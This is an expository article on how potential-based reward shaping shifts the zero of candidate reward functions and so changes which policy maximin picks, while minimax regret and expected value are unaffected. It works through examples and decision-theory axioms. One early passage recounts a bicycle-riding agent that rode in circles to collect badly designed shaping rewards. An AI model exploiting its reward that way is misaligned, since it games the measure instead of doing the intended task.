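# How reward shaping changes worst-case choice among candidate reward functions

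## Rewards, potential shaping and worst-case rules

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can, as measured by a reward function. Writing a reward function that captures what people want is hard, and so is inferring one from their behaviour, because many different functions fit the same evidence. An agent may therefore keep several candidates and choose the course of action whose worst result across them is best. This choice depends partly on where each candidate has its zero, because it compares rewards from different functions. Potential shaping, a standard operation on rewards, moves a function's zero without changing which behaviour is best under that function alone, but it can change which behaviour the worst-case rule picks.

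### Policies and returns

The usual model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over start states, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward R(s,a,s') for every transition from a state s, through an action a, to a state s'. A policy π is a rule that tells the agent which action to take in each state, possibly at random. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards:

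J(π) = E[ R(s_0,a_0,s_1) + γR(s_1,a_1,s_2) + γ²R(s_2,a_2,s_3) + … ]

Suppose a cleaning robot starts in a hallway. It can go to the kitchen or the study, and it then cleans that room forever. Each step ending in the kitchen earns 1, each step ending in the study earns 0.5, and γ is 0.9. The kitchen policy has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The study policy has a return of 5, so the kitchen policy is optimal.

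### Potential shaping and the offset

Learning is slow when rewards are rare, so designers often add extra rewards as hints, but careless hints can backfire. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a bicycle that loses 1 per step and gains 100 at its goal. If it also gains 3 for each step in the right direction, with no matching penalty for steps in the wrong direction, riding in circles becomes better than arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that their bicycle-riding agent did this in practice, driving around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

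The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Choose a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and replace the reward R(s,a,s') by

R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

With no discounting, the bicycle now loses on the way back round whatever reward it gained on the way out. Ng and his co-authors proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the transition probabilities. They also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other added term can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) later proved the converse from weaker assumptions in *Calculus on MDPs*, requiring invariance over a much smaller range of transition probabilities.

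The proof that shaping is harmless takes a few lines. Along any one run of states s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on, the shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + …

The term γΦ(s_1) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s_1) from the second, γ²Φ(s_2) cancels against the third, and so on down the line. After T steps only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) survives. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first of these two terms shrinks to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s_0). The agent does not choose its start state, so averaging over start states gives the same number for every policy. Writing R_i for a reward function, J_i for its returns and Φ_i for the potential added to it, the shaped return is

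J_i(π) − c_i, where c_i is the average of Φ_i over start states.

The number c_i is the offset. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves the result by the same cancelling argument. The result is stronger than the original theorem about optimal policies, because shaping leaves the difference in expected return between any two policies unchanged.

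In the robot example, the only potential that affects a policy's return is that of the hallway, where the robot starts. Let Φ be 2 in the hallway, 5 in the kitchen and 0 in the study. The first step into the kitchen earns 1 + 4.5 − 2 = 3.5, and each later step there earns 1 + 4.5 − 5 = 0.5, for a return of 3.5 + 4.5 = 8. The first step into the study earns 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and each later step there earns 0.5, for a return of 3. Shaping lowers both returns by 2, the potential of the hallway. The kitchen's potential shifts reward from later steps to the first one without changing the return.

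The designer can choose Φ freely, so the offset can be any number. For example, Φ(s) could be the best return achievable from s. Klassen points out that the best achievable shaped return is then zero from every state, which makes learning easy, though a designer who already knew those values would have little need for learning.

Adding the same constant c to every reward is a special case of potential shaping, with Φ = c/(γ − 1) in every state. The shaping term is then γΦ − Φ = (γ − 1)Φ = c. This c is added at each step, unlike the offset c_i, which is subtracted from the return. Here the offset is c/(γ − 1), so subtracting it adds c/(1 − γ) to every return. At γ = 0.9, an extra 0.5 per step adds 5 to every policy's return.

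This equivalence holds only if the task never ends. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that terminal states must have potential zero, which a nonzero constant potential violates. Otherwise the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) depends on when and where the episode stops, and therefore on the policy. In a task that can end, an extra reward on every step gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode, so the optimal policy may change.

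### Three grades of equivalence

Two reward functions agree in the weakest sense when they have the same optimal policies. Suppose the robot has a third room to clean, a bathroom. One reward function gives 1 for the kitchen, 0.5 for the study and 0.2 for the bathroom, and another gives 1, 0.2 and 0.5. Cleaning the kitchen is optimal under both, but the second-best policy is to clean the study under the first and the bathroom under the second.

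A stricter condition is that the two functions rank all policies in the same order, which makes them behaviourally equivalent. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this holds in a given environment exactly when some combination of three operations turns one function into the other: potential shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and redistributing reward among an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, changing the rewards for reaching them from 1 and 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 leaves every policy's expected reward the same.

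The strictest grade requires two reward functions to agree on every comparison between trajectories (complete runs of states and actions) from the same start state, including comparisons between gambles over trajectories. Redistribution no longer preserves this agreement, because a comparison can single out the run in which the outcome with more reward occurred. Skalse and Abate prove that only shaping and positive scaling preserve it.

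So a reward function can have its offset changed by a thousand and still count as equivalent to the original by all three standards.

### Which evidence fixes the offset

Data may not determine the offset. For several kinds of evidence, Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data from a known environment. The table lists the main cases, ignoring transitions that can never occur.

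| Evidence | Changes to the reward that leave the evidence the same | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| All the optimal actions of a perfect demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Open |
| A demonstrator who errs at random in a known way | Shaping and redistribution | Open |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with one common potential at all start states | Open |
| Choices between gambles over whole trajectories | The same, and positive scaling | Open |
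| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with potential zero at all start states | Fixed |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | None | Fixed |

Perfect demonstrations are the least informative of these sources. Skalse and Abate show that, outside the trivial case of one state and two actions, they do not in general determine even the ordering of policies. The demonstrators in the second row are either Boltzmann-rational, taking better actions with exponentially higher probability, or entropy-maximising, giving up some return for randomness. How often they make a mistake depends on how much return it loses, so their behaviour determines the full ordering of policies. It does not determine the offset, because the lost return is a difference between two returns.

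Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories have the same limit. In the model that Skalse and colleagues use, the probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another depends only on the difference between their returns, so any term common to both returns cancels. The Bradley–Terry models used in much of today's reward learning have this form. Comparing trajectories from different start states forces the potential to be equal at those states but does not determine what that shared value is.

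Two rows of the table describe data that can fix the zero of the reward function. A report of a trajectory's actual return fixes it directly. Comparisons between fragments, meaning finite stretches of a trajectory, can also fix it, because a fragment ends before γ^n Φ(s_n) has become negligible and some comparisons set a single transition against an empty fragment, whose return is zero by definition. But Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise. If people compare fragments without any error, their answers give only an order, and in some environments that order is not enough even to find an optimal policy. It would therefore be unwise to rely on ordinary preference data to fix the zero of a reward function.

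### Choosing without probabilities

Each piece of evidence rules out some reward functions, but a set of candidates tends to remain. Call each candidate a reward hypothesis, R_i, and let J_i(π) be the return of policy π under R_i. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, describe how such a set arises from bounds that a user or expert supplies, from answers to questions, or from observed behaviour.

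Many learning algorithms then pick one of the remaining candidates and optimise it as though it were correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that nothing justifies the particular choice and that the method gives no estimate of the loss if the choice is wrong. A more careful agent could assign probabilities to the candidates and maximise expected return. But when two candidates fit every possible observation equally well, data never changes their relative odds, so it cannot correct a bad initial guess. Someone who does not trust any such guess has reason to look for a rule that does not need one.

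Maximin is the simplest candidate. It picks the policy with the highest worst-case return:

max over π of min over i of J_i(π).

Maximin guarantees that the agent gets at least the worst-case return, whichever hypothesis is right. Minimax regret instead picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where the regret of a policy under a hypothesis is the best return achievable under that hypothesis minus the policy's return. Regan and Boutilier trace the criterion to the statistician Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. If the chosen policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy could have done better by more than δ, whichever hypothesis is right.

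The two rules can disagree in the two-room house. Let R_1 be the original reward function, which gives 1 for the kitchen and 0.5 for the study, and let R_2 give 0.1 for the kitchen and 0.3 for the study.

| Policy | Return under R_1 | Return under R_2 | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the kitchen | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean the study | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Maximin picks the study, where the robot is guaranteed at least 3. Minimax regret picks the kitchen, because choosing the study would forgo 5 if R_1 were right, while choosing the kitchen would forgo only 2 if R_2 were. Letting the robot choose its room at random doesn't change the maximin choice. Under minimax regret, the robot would then go to the kitchen with probability 5/7, which lowers the largest regret to about 1.4.

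Regan and Boutilier favour regret over maximin, which they regard as conservative because it optimises against the worst possible reward function even where no policy could do well. A low return counts as regret only if some other policy would have done better under the same hypothesis. Lazzati and Metelli also minimise a worst-case loss, because they have a set of rewards and no distribution over it. For the task of choosing a policy, their loss is regret. Maximin has been more popular in work on imprecisely specified decision processes, partly because dynamic programming can often solve it one time step at a time, which does not seem possible for minimax regret. Both rules can be criticised for letting one far-fetched hypothesis decide the outcome, so the result depends heavily on which hypotheses are included in the set.

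Maximin and minimax regret are also both sensitive to scale. Multiplying R_2 by ten does not change which behaviour is best under R_2, but it raises the returns to 10 for the kitchen and 30 for the study. Maximin now picks the kitchen, whose worst return is 10, compared with 5 for the study. Between the two unrandomised policies, minimax regret switches to the study, whose largest regret is 5, compared with 20 for the kitchen. How to put different reward functions on a common scale is a separate problem. From here on, every hypothesis keeps its scale, and only its zero moves.

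## How shaping one hypothesis changes the maximin policy

Suppose an agent has two reward hypotheses, R_1 and R_2, and chooses among three policies at its start state. Policy A earns a lot if R_1 is right and nothing if R_2 is right. Policy C is the other way round, and policy B does fairly well under both.

| Policy | Return under R_1 | Return under R_2 | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
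| B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Maximin picks B, which earns 6 whichever hypothesis is right.

Shaping R_1 with a potential Φ_1 that is 10 at the start state lowers every policy's return under R_1 by the offset, 10. An agent certain of R_1 would still choose A, with B second and C last, but an agent that uses maximin chooses a different policy than before. The next table shows this case and the case where R_2 has the potential of 10 instead. Each pair gives the return under R_1 and then under R_2.

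| | No shaping | Φ_1 = 10 at the start | Φ_2 = 10 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns of A | 10, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, −10 |
| Returns of B | 6, 6 | −4, 6 | 6, −4 |
| Returns of C | 0, 8 | −10, 8 | 0, −2 |
| Worst returns of A, B, C | 0, 6, 0 | 0, −4, −10 | −10, −4, −2 |
| Maximin choice | B | A | C |

Any of the three policies can be the maximin choice, even though the ranking under each hypothesis stays the same. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) notes this sensitivity in robots that plan for the worst of several reward functions.

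A maximin agent judges each policy by the hypothesis that gives it the lowest value. If R_1 is shaped downwards until it gives the lowest value for every policy, the agent behaves as though R_1 were certain. This may seem odd, since one might expect the agent to pay less attention to a hypothesis under which every policy looks bad.

### Randomised policies

In these three cases, the agent cannot do better than the table shows by picking among A, B and C at random. Randomising often helps a maximin agent in other cases, because a mixture can balance one hypothesis against another.

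Without shaping, B remains the only maximin choice even when the agent can mix policies. A policy's worst return is never more than the average of its two returns, and that average is 5 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C. No mixture can therefore have a worst return above 6, and only B on its own reaches 6. With Φ_1 = 10, the returns under R_1 are 0 for A, −4 for B and −10 for C. Any mixture that includes B or C has a negative return under R_1, so A, whose worst return is 0, is the only maximin choice. With Φ_2 = 10, the returns under R_2 are −10 for A, −4 for B and −2 for C, so the best possible worst return is −2, and only C reaches it.

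For smaller offsets, randomising does make a difference. Let d be the offset of R_1, with R_2 left unchanged. An agent that cannot randomise picks B until d reaches 6, then switches to A. If the agent can randomise, its maximin policy for any d between 0 and 10 picks A with probability d/10 and B otherwise, which makes both shaped returns equal to 6 − 0.6d. At d = 5 it picks A and B with equal probability, and its expected return is 8 under the original R_1 and 3 under the original R_2. Offsetting R_2 instead shifts the policy gradually towards C, until it always picks C at an offset of 8. Randomising therefore makes the policy change gradually rather than suddenly, but it also means that even a small offset does harm.

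### When one hypothesis decides alone

A single scenario can also determine the maximin choice in economic problems without reward shaping. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, consider a firm that does not know whether it faces a recession or a boom, where every possible recession profit is lower than every possible boom profit. Maximin then ranks the firm's options by their recession profits alone.

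Their main result concerns the axioms that theorists use to justify maximin. If the ranges of possible payoffs overlap across states of the world, maximin is the only rule that satisfies these axioms. If the recession payoffs all lie below the boom payoffs, the same axioms also allow the opposite policy, which ignores the recession and ranks the options by their worst profit in a boom. The axiom that should force a comparison between the two states never applies, because no payoff can occur in both.

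An offset can create this situation. Without shaping, the returns of A, B and C run from 0 to 10 under R_1 and from 0 to 8 under R_2. Setting Φ_1 = 10 shifts the R_1 range to −10 to 0, so the two ranges meet only at 0, and Puppe and Schlag show that a single shared point is not enough. If Φ_2 = 10 instead, the ranges do not meet at all. If the listed returns are the only possible ones, the axioms single out maximin before the shaping but not after it, even though the task and each hypothesis's ranking are unchanged.

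### Levels and differences

Shaping can change the maximin policy, but it doesn't change which policy is best under a single hypothesis. If we plot each policy as a point, with its return under R_1 on the horizontal axis and its return under R_2 on the vertical axis, shaping R_1 moves all the points sideways by the same distance, and shaping R_2 moves them all up or down by the same distance. An agent certain of R_1 chooses the point furthest to the right. That choice depends only on the horizontal differences between points, which shaping doesn't change. For example, A is 4 to the right of B both before and after shaping.

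Maximin also depends on where the points lie relative to the diagonal, the line on which the two returns are equal. A policy's worst return is its return under R_2 if it lies below the diagonal, and its return under R_1 if it lies above. One way to find the maximin policy is to slide an L up the diagonal, with its corner on the line and its arms pointing up and right. The maximin policy is the last one that lies inside the L or on its edge. Without shaping, the corner stops at (6, 6), which is B.

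Sliding all the points 10 to the left has the same effect as leaving them in place and sliding the diagonal 10 to the right. The diagonal then passes through (10, 0), and the corner stops at that point, which is A. With Φ_2 = 10, the diagonal passes through (0, 10) instead. The corner stops at (−2, 8), and C is the last policy on the edge of the L.

Decision theorists identified this property of maximin long before anyone applied maximin to learned rewards. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) uses axioms to study rules for choosing without probabilities. Its unknown state of nature corresponds to the unknown reward function here. One of Milnor's conditions, column linearity, requires that adding a constant to the utility of every option in one state leave the choice unchanged (restated in Maskin, 1979, *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*). An offset is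 such a constant, so maximin violates column linearity in the A, B, C example.

Maximin does meet a weaker condition, which Maskin lists as Milnor's linearity, that adding the same constant in every state must not change the choice. Only one rule satisfies full column linearity together with a consistent ordering of the options, indifference to how states and options are labelled, and a ban on choosing an option that another beats in every state. That rule is the principle of insufficient reason, which treats all states as equally probable and picks the option with the highest average utility. Someone who adopted maximin to avoid assigning probabilities, but who also requires full column linearity, would therefore have to give up one of the other conditions.

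### Which policies an offset can select

In the example, offsets can make any of the three policies a maximin choice. A policy is weakly Pareto-optimal if no other policy beats it under every hypothesis. For a finite set of hypotheses, offsets can make a policy a maximin choice, possibly tied with others, if and only if it is weakly Pareto-optimal.

For the first half of the proof, take a weakly Pareto-optimal policy π* and set each offset equal to that policy's own return:

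c_i = J_i(π*).

The shaped return of π* is then zero under every hypothesis, so its worst return is also zero. Another policy π could have a higher worst return only if J_i(π) − J_i(π*) were positive for every i. But π would then have a higher return than π* under every hypothesis, which contradicts the assumption. A designer can always produce these offsets by setting Φ_i to J_i(π*) at every start state.

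For the other half, suppose that π* is not weakly Pareto-optimal, so that some policy π beats it under every hypothesis. Subtracting c_i from both returns leaves π ahead under every hypothesis. Let k be the hypothesis under which π has its lowest shaped return. Then

min over i of [J_i(π) − c_i] = J_k(π) − c_k > J_k(π*) − c_k ≥ min over i of [J_i(π*) − c_i].

So π has a higher worst-case return than π* for any offsets, and maximin never picks π*. For example, maximin would never pick a fourth policy that earned 5 under both R_1 and R_2, because B earns more under both.

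The second half requires a finite set of hypotheses. With infinitely many, one policy might earn 1 under the first, 1/2 under the second, 1/3 under the third and so on, while another policy earns 0 under all of them. The first policy earns more under every hypothesis, but its returns get arbitrarily close to 0, so both policies have a worst-case value of 0 and maximin ranks them equally.

### The same result in multi-objective optimisation

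The theorem is a special case of a known result about choosing among plans that serve several objectives. Wierzbicki (1980), in *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making*, imagines an idealised organisation in which a boss names a target level for each objective and a staff proposes a plan. If the targets are out of reach, the staff comes as close to them as it can, and if the targets are easy, it exceeds them. The list of targets is the reference point. One simple way to score a plan with results q_1, q_2 and so on against targets r_1, r_2 and so on is

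min over i of (q_i − r_i).

This score is the shaped worst-case return, with hypotheses in place of objectives and offsets in place of targets. For a family of scoring functions that includes this one, Wierzbicki proved that any plan with the highest score is weakly Pareto-optimal. He also proved the converse used above, that a weakly Pareto-optimal plan gets the highest score, which is zero, when the reference point is set to that plan's own results. He concluded that the boss has full control, since the boss can obtain any such plan just by moving the reference point, whatever else the staff prefers.

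The targets are attainable if and only if the highest score is at least 0. Without shaping, the targets are (0, 0), and the best score is 6 because B exceeds both targets by 6. With Φ_1 = 10, the targets are (10, 0), which A meets exactly, so the best score is 0. With Φ_2 = 10, the targets are (0, 10), which no policy can meet, and the best score is −2.

In *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, Wierzbicki (1979) treats the power of the reference point as the method's attraction. He argues that decision-makers find it more natural to name goals than to state how much of one objective they would trade for another, and that any point can serve as the reference, attainable or not. The reference point still usually stands for values that somebody wants, as *Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression* (2026) notes.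 An offset has the same effect as a reference point, even though nobody wanted it. Skalse, Abate and others showed that behaviour does not reveal the offset, so the target depends on which reward function a learning method returns.

Maximin can also tie a policy with one that is never better and sometimes worse. If we add a policy D to the example, with returns of 10 under R_1 and −3 under R_2, then A does as well as D under R_1 and better under R_2, so there is no reason to choose D over A. But no policy beats D under both hypotheses, so D is weakly Pareto-optimal, and subtracting offsets of 10 and −3 leaves both A and D with a worst return of 0. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, warns for this reason that max-min should be used "with extreme care, if at all". The standard fix adds a very small multiple of the sum of the differences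 q_i − r_i to the score. *Quality Indicators for Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point* (2023) gives one millionth as an example of the multiple. This puts A ahead of D, but the offsets still set the reference point in the main part of the score.

### Offsets compared with probabilities

Offsets give as much control over the agent's policy as probabilities do. If the agent may randomise, the achievable combinations of returns form a convex set. A standard separation argument then shows that a policy is weakly Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises expected return for some assignment of probabilities to the hypotheses. In the example, maximising expected return gives A if R_1 has a probability above 0.6, C if it has a probability below 0.25, and B in between. Setting Φ_1 to 10 therefore leads a maximin agent to the same choice as maximising expected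 return with a probability above 0.6 on R_1, although maximin doesn't use probabilities.

If the agent cannot randomise, offsets give even more freedom. Suppose it must choose among A, B, C and a policy E with returns of 7.5 and 2. No probabilities make E the best choice in expectation, because E beats B only if R_1 has a probability above about 0.73, and beats A only if that probability is below about 0.44. But offsets of 7.5 and 2 make E the maximin choice, with a worst return of 0, against −1.5 for B and −2 for A. Wierzbicki considers this an advantage of reference points over weighted sums, because a decision-maker can reach options that no weights would select. If the agent can randomise, E is no longer the maximin choice, since an even mixture of A and B earns 8 and 3, which is more than E earns under either reward function.

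### A limit on the loss

Small differences between offsets can do only limited damage. The bound that follows is a derivation, not a published theorem. Let π_0 be the maximin policy before shaping, with worst return V, and let π_c be the policy that maximin picks after shaping. Write c_max and c_min for the largest and smallest offsets, counting an unshaped hypothesis as having an offset of 0. Then

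min J_i(π_c) ≥ min [J_i(π_c) − c_i] + c_min
≥ min [J_i(π_0) − c_i] + c_min
≥ V − c_max + c_min,

where each minimum is over the hypotheses. The first line holds because adding c_i back raises every return by at least c_min. The second holds because π_c has the best worst return after shaping, so π_0 cannot do better there. The third holds because shaping lowers the returns of π_0 by at most c_max. Measured by the original reward functions, then, the new policy's worst return is at most c_max − c_min below the best available.

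In the example, the offsets 10 and 0 have a spread of 10, and moving from B to A lowers the original worst return by 6, from 6 to 0. This loss is well below the bound, but no smaller bound would hold in general, because an agent that cannot randomise would still switch to A if the offset of 10 were reduced to just above 6. It would then lose 6, almost the whole spread.

The choice therefore cannot change if π_0's worst return exceeds every other policy's by more than the spread. Among the three unrandomised policies, B's worst return is 6 higher than the next best, so any spread below 6 leaves the choice unchanged. Allowing randomised policies removes this margin, because mixtures that are nearly all B have worst returns just below 6. In practice, one could check by moving each offset slightly in turn and seeing whether the choice changes. Wierzbicki proposed a similar exercise to show a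 decision-maker the neighbouring options, shifting the reference point along one objective at a time.

The bound is useful to someone who knows roughly how large the offsets are. A designer who has used only potentials between 0 and 2, on reward functions whose zero points were sound before shaping, can lose at most 2. Rewards inferred from behaviour usually have no such limit.

The bound measures loss on the assumption that the original zeros are correct. Someone who took the version with Φ_1 = 10 as correct would instead object to choosing B. A guarantees 0 and B only −4, so an agent that picks B loses 4. The two versions of R_1 are behaviourally equivalent, so we can't tell from the ranking of policies under R_1 which zeros are correct.

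### Equal offsets and unlimited offsets

If every hypothesis has the same offset c, every policy's worst return falls by c and the choice stays the same. In the picture, all the points move diagonally by the same amount. Only differences between offsets affect the choice, so three hypotheses give two degrees of freedom. Suppose the task never ends, γ is 0.9, and a designer adds 1 to the reward at every step. Every return then rises by 10. If the designer does this to both R_1 and R_2, maximin still picks B. If the designer does it to R_2 alone, the worst returns become 10 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C, and maximin picks A, as it did when shaping lowered R_1 by 10.

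If an agent includes every shaped version of each hypothesis in its set to avoid depending on any one offset, maximin can no longer choose between policies. This happens even with a single reward function R_1. Across the shaped versions of R_1, a policy π has returns J_1(π) − c, where c can be any number. Since c can be arbitrarily large, every policy has a worst-case value of minus infinity, and they all tie. Adding other hypotheses doesn't help, because a larger set cannot raise the worst case.

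The unrestricted set of reward functions that fit a demonstrator's behaviour is a set of this kind. Maximin is therefore unusable over the whole set, and an agent that gets an answer from maximin must have left out some of the reward functions that fit.

If the agent limits the offsets, maximin gives an answer again, but the answer is just as arbitrary. Suppose the agent includes every version of R_i whose offset lies between a lower limit and an upper limit u_i. For each hypothesis, the version with offset u_i gives the lowest return, so the worst case for π is the minimum over i of J_i(π) − u_i. The agent therefore chooses as if it had kept only that version of each hypothesis. If all the upper limits are equal, it chooses as it did before any shaping. That choice still depends on which version of each R_i the agent started with, because the limits are measured from that version. Had the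 agent started with the version of R_1 in which Φ_1 is 10, the same equal limits would have led it to A instead of B.

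## Which decision rules are unaffected: expected value and minimax regret

Maximin and minimax regret both judge a policy by its worst case. The offsets from shaping a hypothesis can change the maximin choice, but they never change the minimax regret choice, provided that returns run over the full horizon and the environment stays fixed.

### Why offsets cancel inside regret

Shaping lowers every return under R_i by the same c_i, including the best one, so the regret of a policy π after shaping is

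max over π' of [J_i(π') − c_i] − [J_i(π) − c_i] = max over π' of J_i(π') − J_i(π).

The right-hand side is the regret before shaping. Shaping therefore doesn't change any policy's regret under any hypothesis, so it doesn't change the policy's largest regret either. The proof needs only that c_i is the same for every policy. If the agent stopped adding up rewards after T steps, the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) would depend on the policy and would not cancel.

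In the example with policies A, B and C, the best return is 10 under R_1 and 8 under R_2. With Φ_1 = 10, the best return under R_1 drops to 0, but the regrets in the table stay the same.

| Policy | Regret under R_1 | Regret under R_2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 |

An agent that cannot randomise picks B. An agent that can randomise picks A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, so its expected regret is 3.2 under both hypotheses. No mixture has a lower maximum regret. With weights of 0.6 on R_1 and 0.4 on R_2, the average regret is 3.2 for A, 3.2 for B and 6 for C, so every mixture averages at least 3.2, and a policy's largest regret is never below its average.

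An agent that uses minimax regret can also include every shaped version of each hypothesis in its set without changing its choice, because a policy has the same regret under every version of R_i. Under maximin, including them made all policies tie at minus infinity.

### Regret as maximin with a particular zero

Minimising the largest regret is the same as maximising the smallest value of

J_i(π) − max over π' of J_i(π').

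Minimax regret is maximin applied after shaping each candidate R_i to subtract the best return achievable under it, so that the best policy for each candidate scores zero. A designer could produce these offsets by setting the potential Φ_i(s) to the best return achievable from s under R_i, which Klassen recommends for easy learning.

In the example, the offsets are 10 and 8. Only their difference affects the choice, so the result is the same as if R_1 alone had an offset of 2. With that offset, the randomised maximin policy picks A with probability 2/10, as minimax regret does. Shaping doesn't affect minimax regret because the rule resets each reward function's zero point, whatever it was before.

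In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) calls regret "loss" because he found the word "regret" charged with emotion. He notes that loss equals negative income in a given state of the world exactly when the best act in that state has an income of zero. Abraham Wald, whose minimax rule Savage was revising, always stated the rule in terms of negative income, which makes it maximin. But Wald regarded problems where the best act earns zero in every state as typical, and the two versions of the rule agree in those problems.

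One of Savage's examples is a guessing game with three coins, either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny. The player must guess whether the odd coin is a penny or a dime. A wrong guess costs 8, and looking at one coin before guessing costs 1. The player also pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime. Savage points out that the tax and bonus, which are offsets, are irrelevant to the loss because the player's decision does not affect them. The minimax regret policy is to look at a coin chosen at random and guess that the odd coin is the other kind. This guess is wrong one time in three, so the expected loss is 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67, in every state.

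Maximin would recommend the same policy without the tax and the bonus, but with them it recommends saying "penny" without looking. The tax and the bonus make every possible income when the odd coin is a penny lower than every possible income when it is a dime, so the worst case is always one in which "penny" is the right answer.

### Expected value and the rules between it and maximin

Suppose an agent gives hypothesis i a probability p_i and maximises the expected return, the sum of p_i J_i(π). Shaping subtracts the sum of p_i c_i from this, which is the same amount for every policy. With equal probabilities, A, B and C score 5, 6 and 4 before shaping and 0, 1 and −1 with Φ_1 = 10, so B stays ahead by 1. This result requires the agent to keep the same probabilities after shaping, which is reasonable if the shaped and unshaped versions fit its evidence equally well.

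Several well-known rules fall between expected value and maximin:

- Hurwicz's rule scores an option by a weighted average of its best and worst results. Leonid Hurwicz proposed it in 1951 for cases where the evidence is too sparse to support probabilities, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts.
- Conditional value at risk averages an option's results over the least favourable part of a probability distribution, such as the worst tenth.
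- Mean minus standard deviation takes the average result and subtracts some multiple of the spread.
- Maxmin expected utility, for which Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms in 1989, uses a set of probability distributions and scores an option by its lowest expected value across the set.

All four are sensitive to offsets. With two equally probable hypotheses, we can even choose their settings so that they become the same rule. Give the best result a weight of 0.3 in Hurwicz's rule, average over the worst five-sevenths of the distribution, subtract 0.4 standard deviations, or let the probability of R_1 range from 0.3 to 0.7 in maxmin expected utility. In each case the score of a policy is

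0.7 × (its lower return) + 0.3 × (its higher return).

| Policy | Score without shaping | Score with Φ_1 = 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| B | 6 | −1 | −7 |
| C | 2.4 | −4.6 | −7 |

All four rules switch from B to A. The offset lowers A's score by only 3 because R_1 gives A its higher return, which has a weight of 0.3. After shaping, R_1 gives B and C their lower returns, so the offset has a weight of 0.7 in their scores. Expected value gives R_1 the same weight for every policy, so all the scores fall equally. The four rules are unaffected by shaping only at settings where they reduce to expected value, such as when the set of probability distributions contains just one.

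Hurwicz was more interested in the family of rules that depend only on the best and worst results. He proved that any rule satisfying four conditions belongs to this family. Its preferences must be consistent, it must respect dominance, it must not matter which state yields which result, and merging two states must change nothing if each option gives the same result in both.

No rule that satisfies these conditions is unaffected by offsets. For example, suppose that under four hypotheses policy P has returns of 0, 0, 0 and 1, and policy Q has returns of 0, 1, 1 and 1. Both have a worst return of 0 and a best return of 1, so the rule ranks them equally. If shaping raises the returns under the four hypotheses by 5, 0, 10 and 5, P has returns of 5, 0, 10 and 6, and Q has returns of 5, 1, 11 and 6. Q's worst and best returns (1 and 11) are now higher than P's (0 and 10), so the rule must rank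 Q higher.

A rule unaffected by shaping must therefore break one of Hurwicz's conditions. Minimax regret breaks the third, because it depends on which hypothesis yields which return. If C's returns were swapped, to 8 under R_1 and 0 under R_2, the best return under R_2 would be B's 6, and C's largest regret would fall from 10 to 6. Expected value with equal probabilities breaks the fourth, because merging two hypotheses changes the weight of the others.

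### Milnor's axioms

Milnor's study of choice under ignorance, published in final form in 1954, represents a decision problem as a table with a row for each option and a column for each state, which here is a reward hypothesis. Within a given menu of options, maximin, minimax regret, Hurwicz's rule and expected value with equal probabilities all produce a consistent ranking, ignore how we label the options and hypotheses, rank an option above any other that it beats in every column, and do not reverse a strict preference because of an arbitrarily small change in the numbers. They differ on four further axioms.

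| Axiom | Maximin | Minimax regret | Equal probabilities | Hurwicz's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column linearity: adding a constant to a column changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Row adjunction: a new option does not change how the old ones rank | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Column duplication: listing a hypothesis twice changes nothing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Convexity: mixing two equally good options is never worse than either | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

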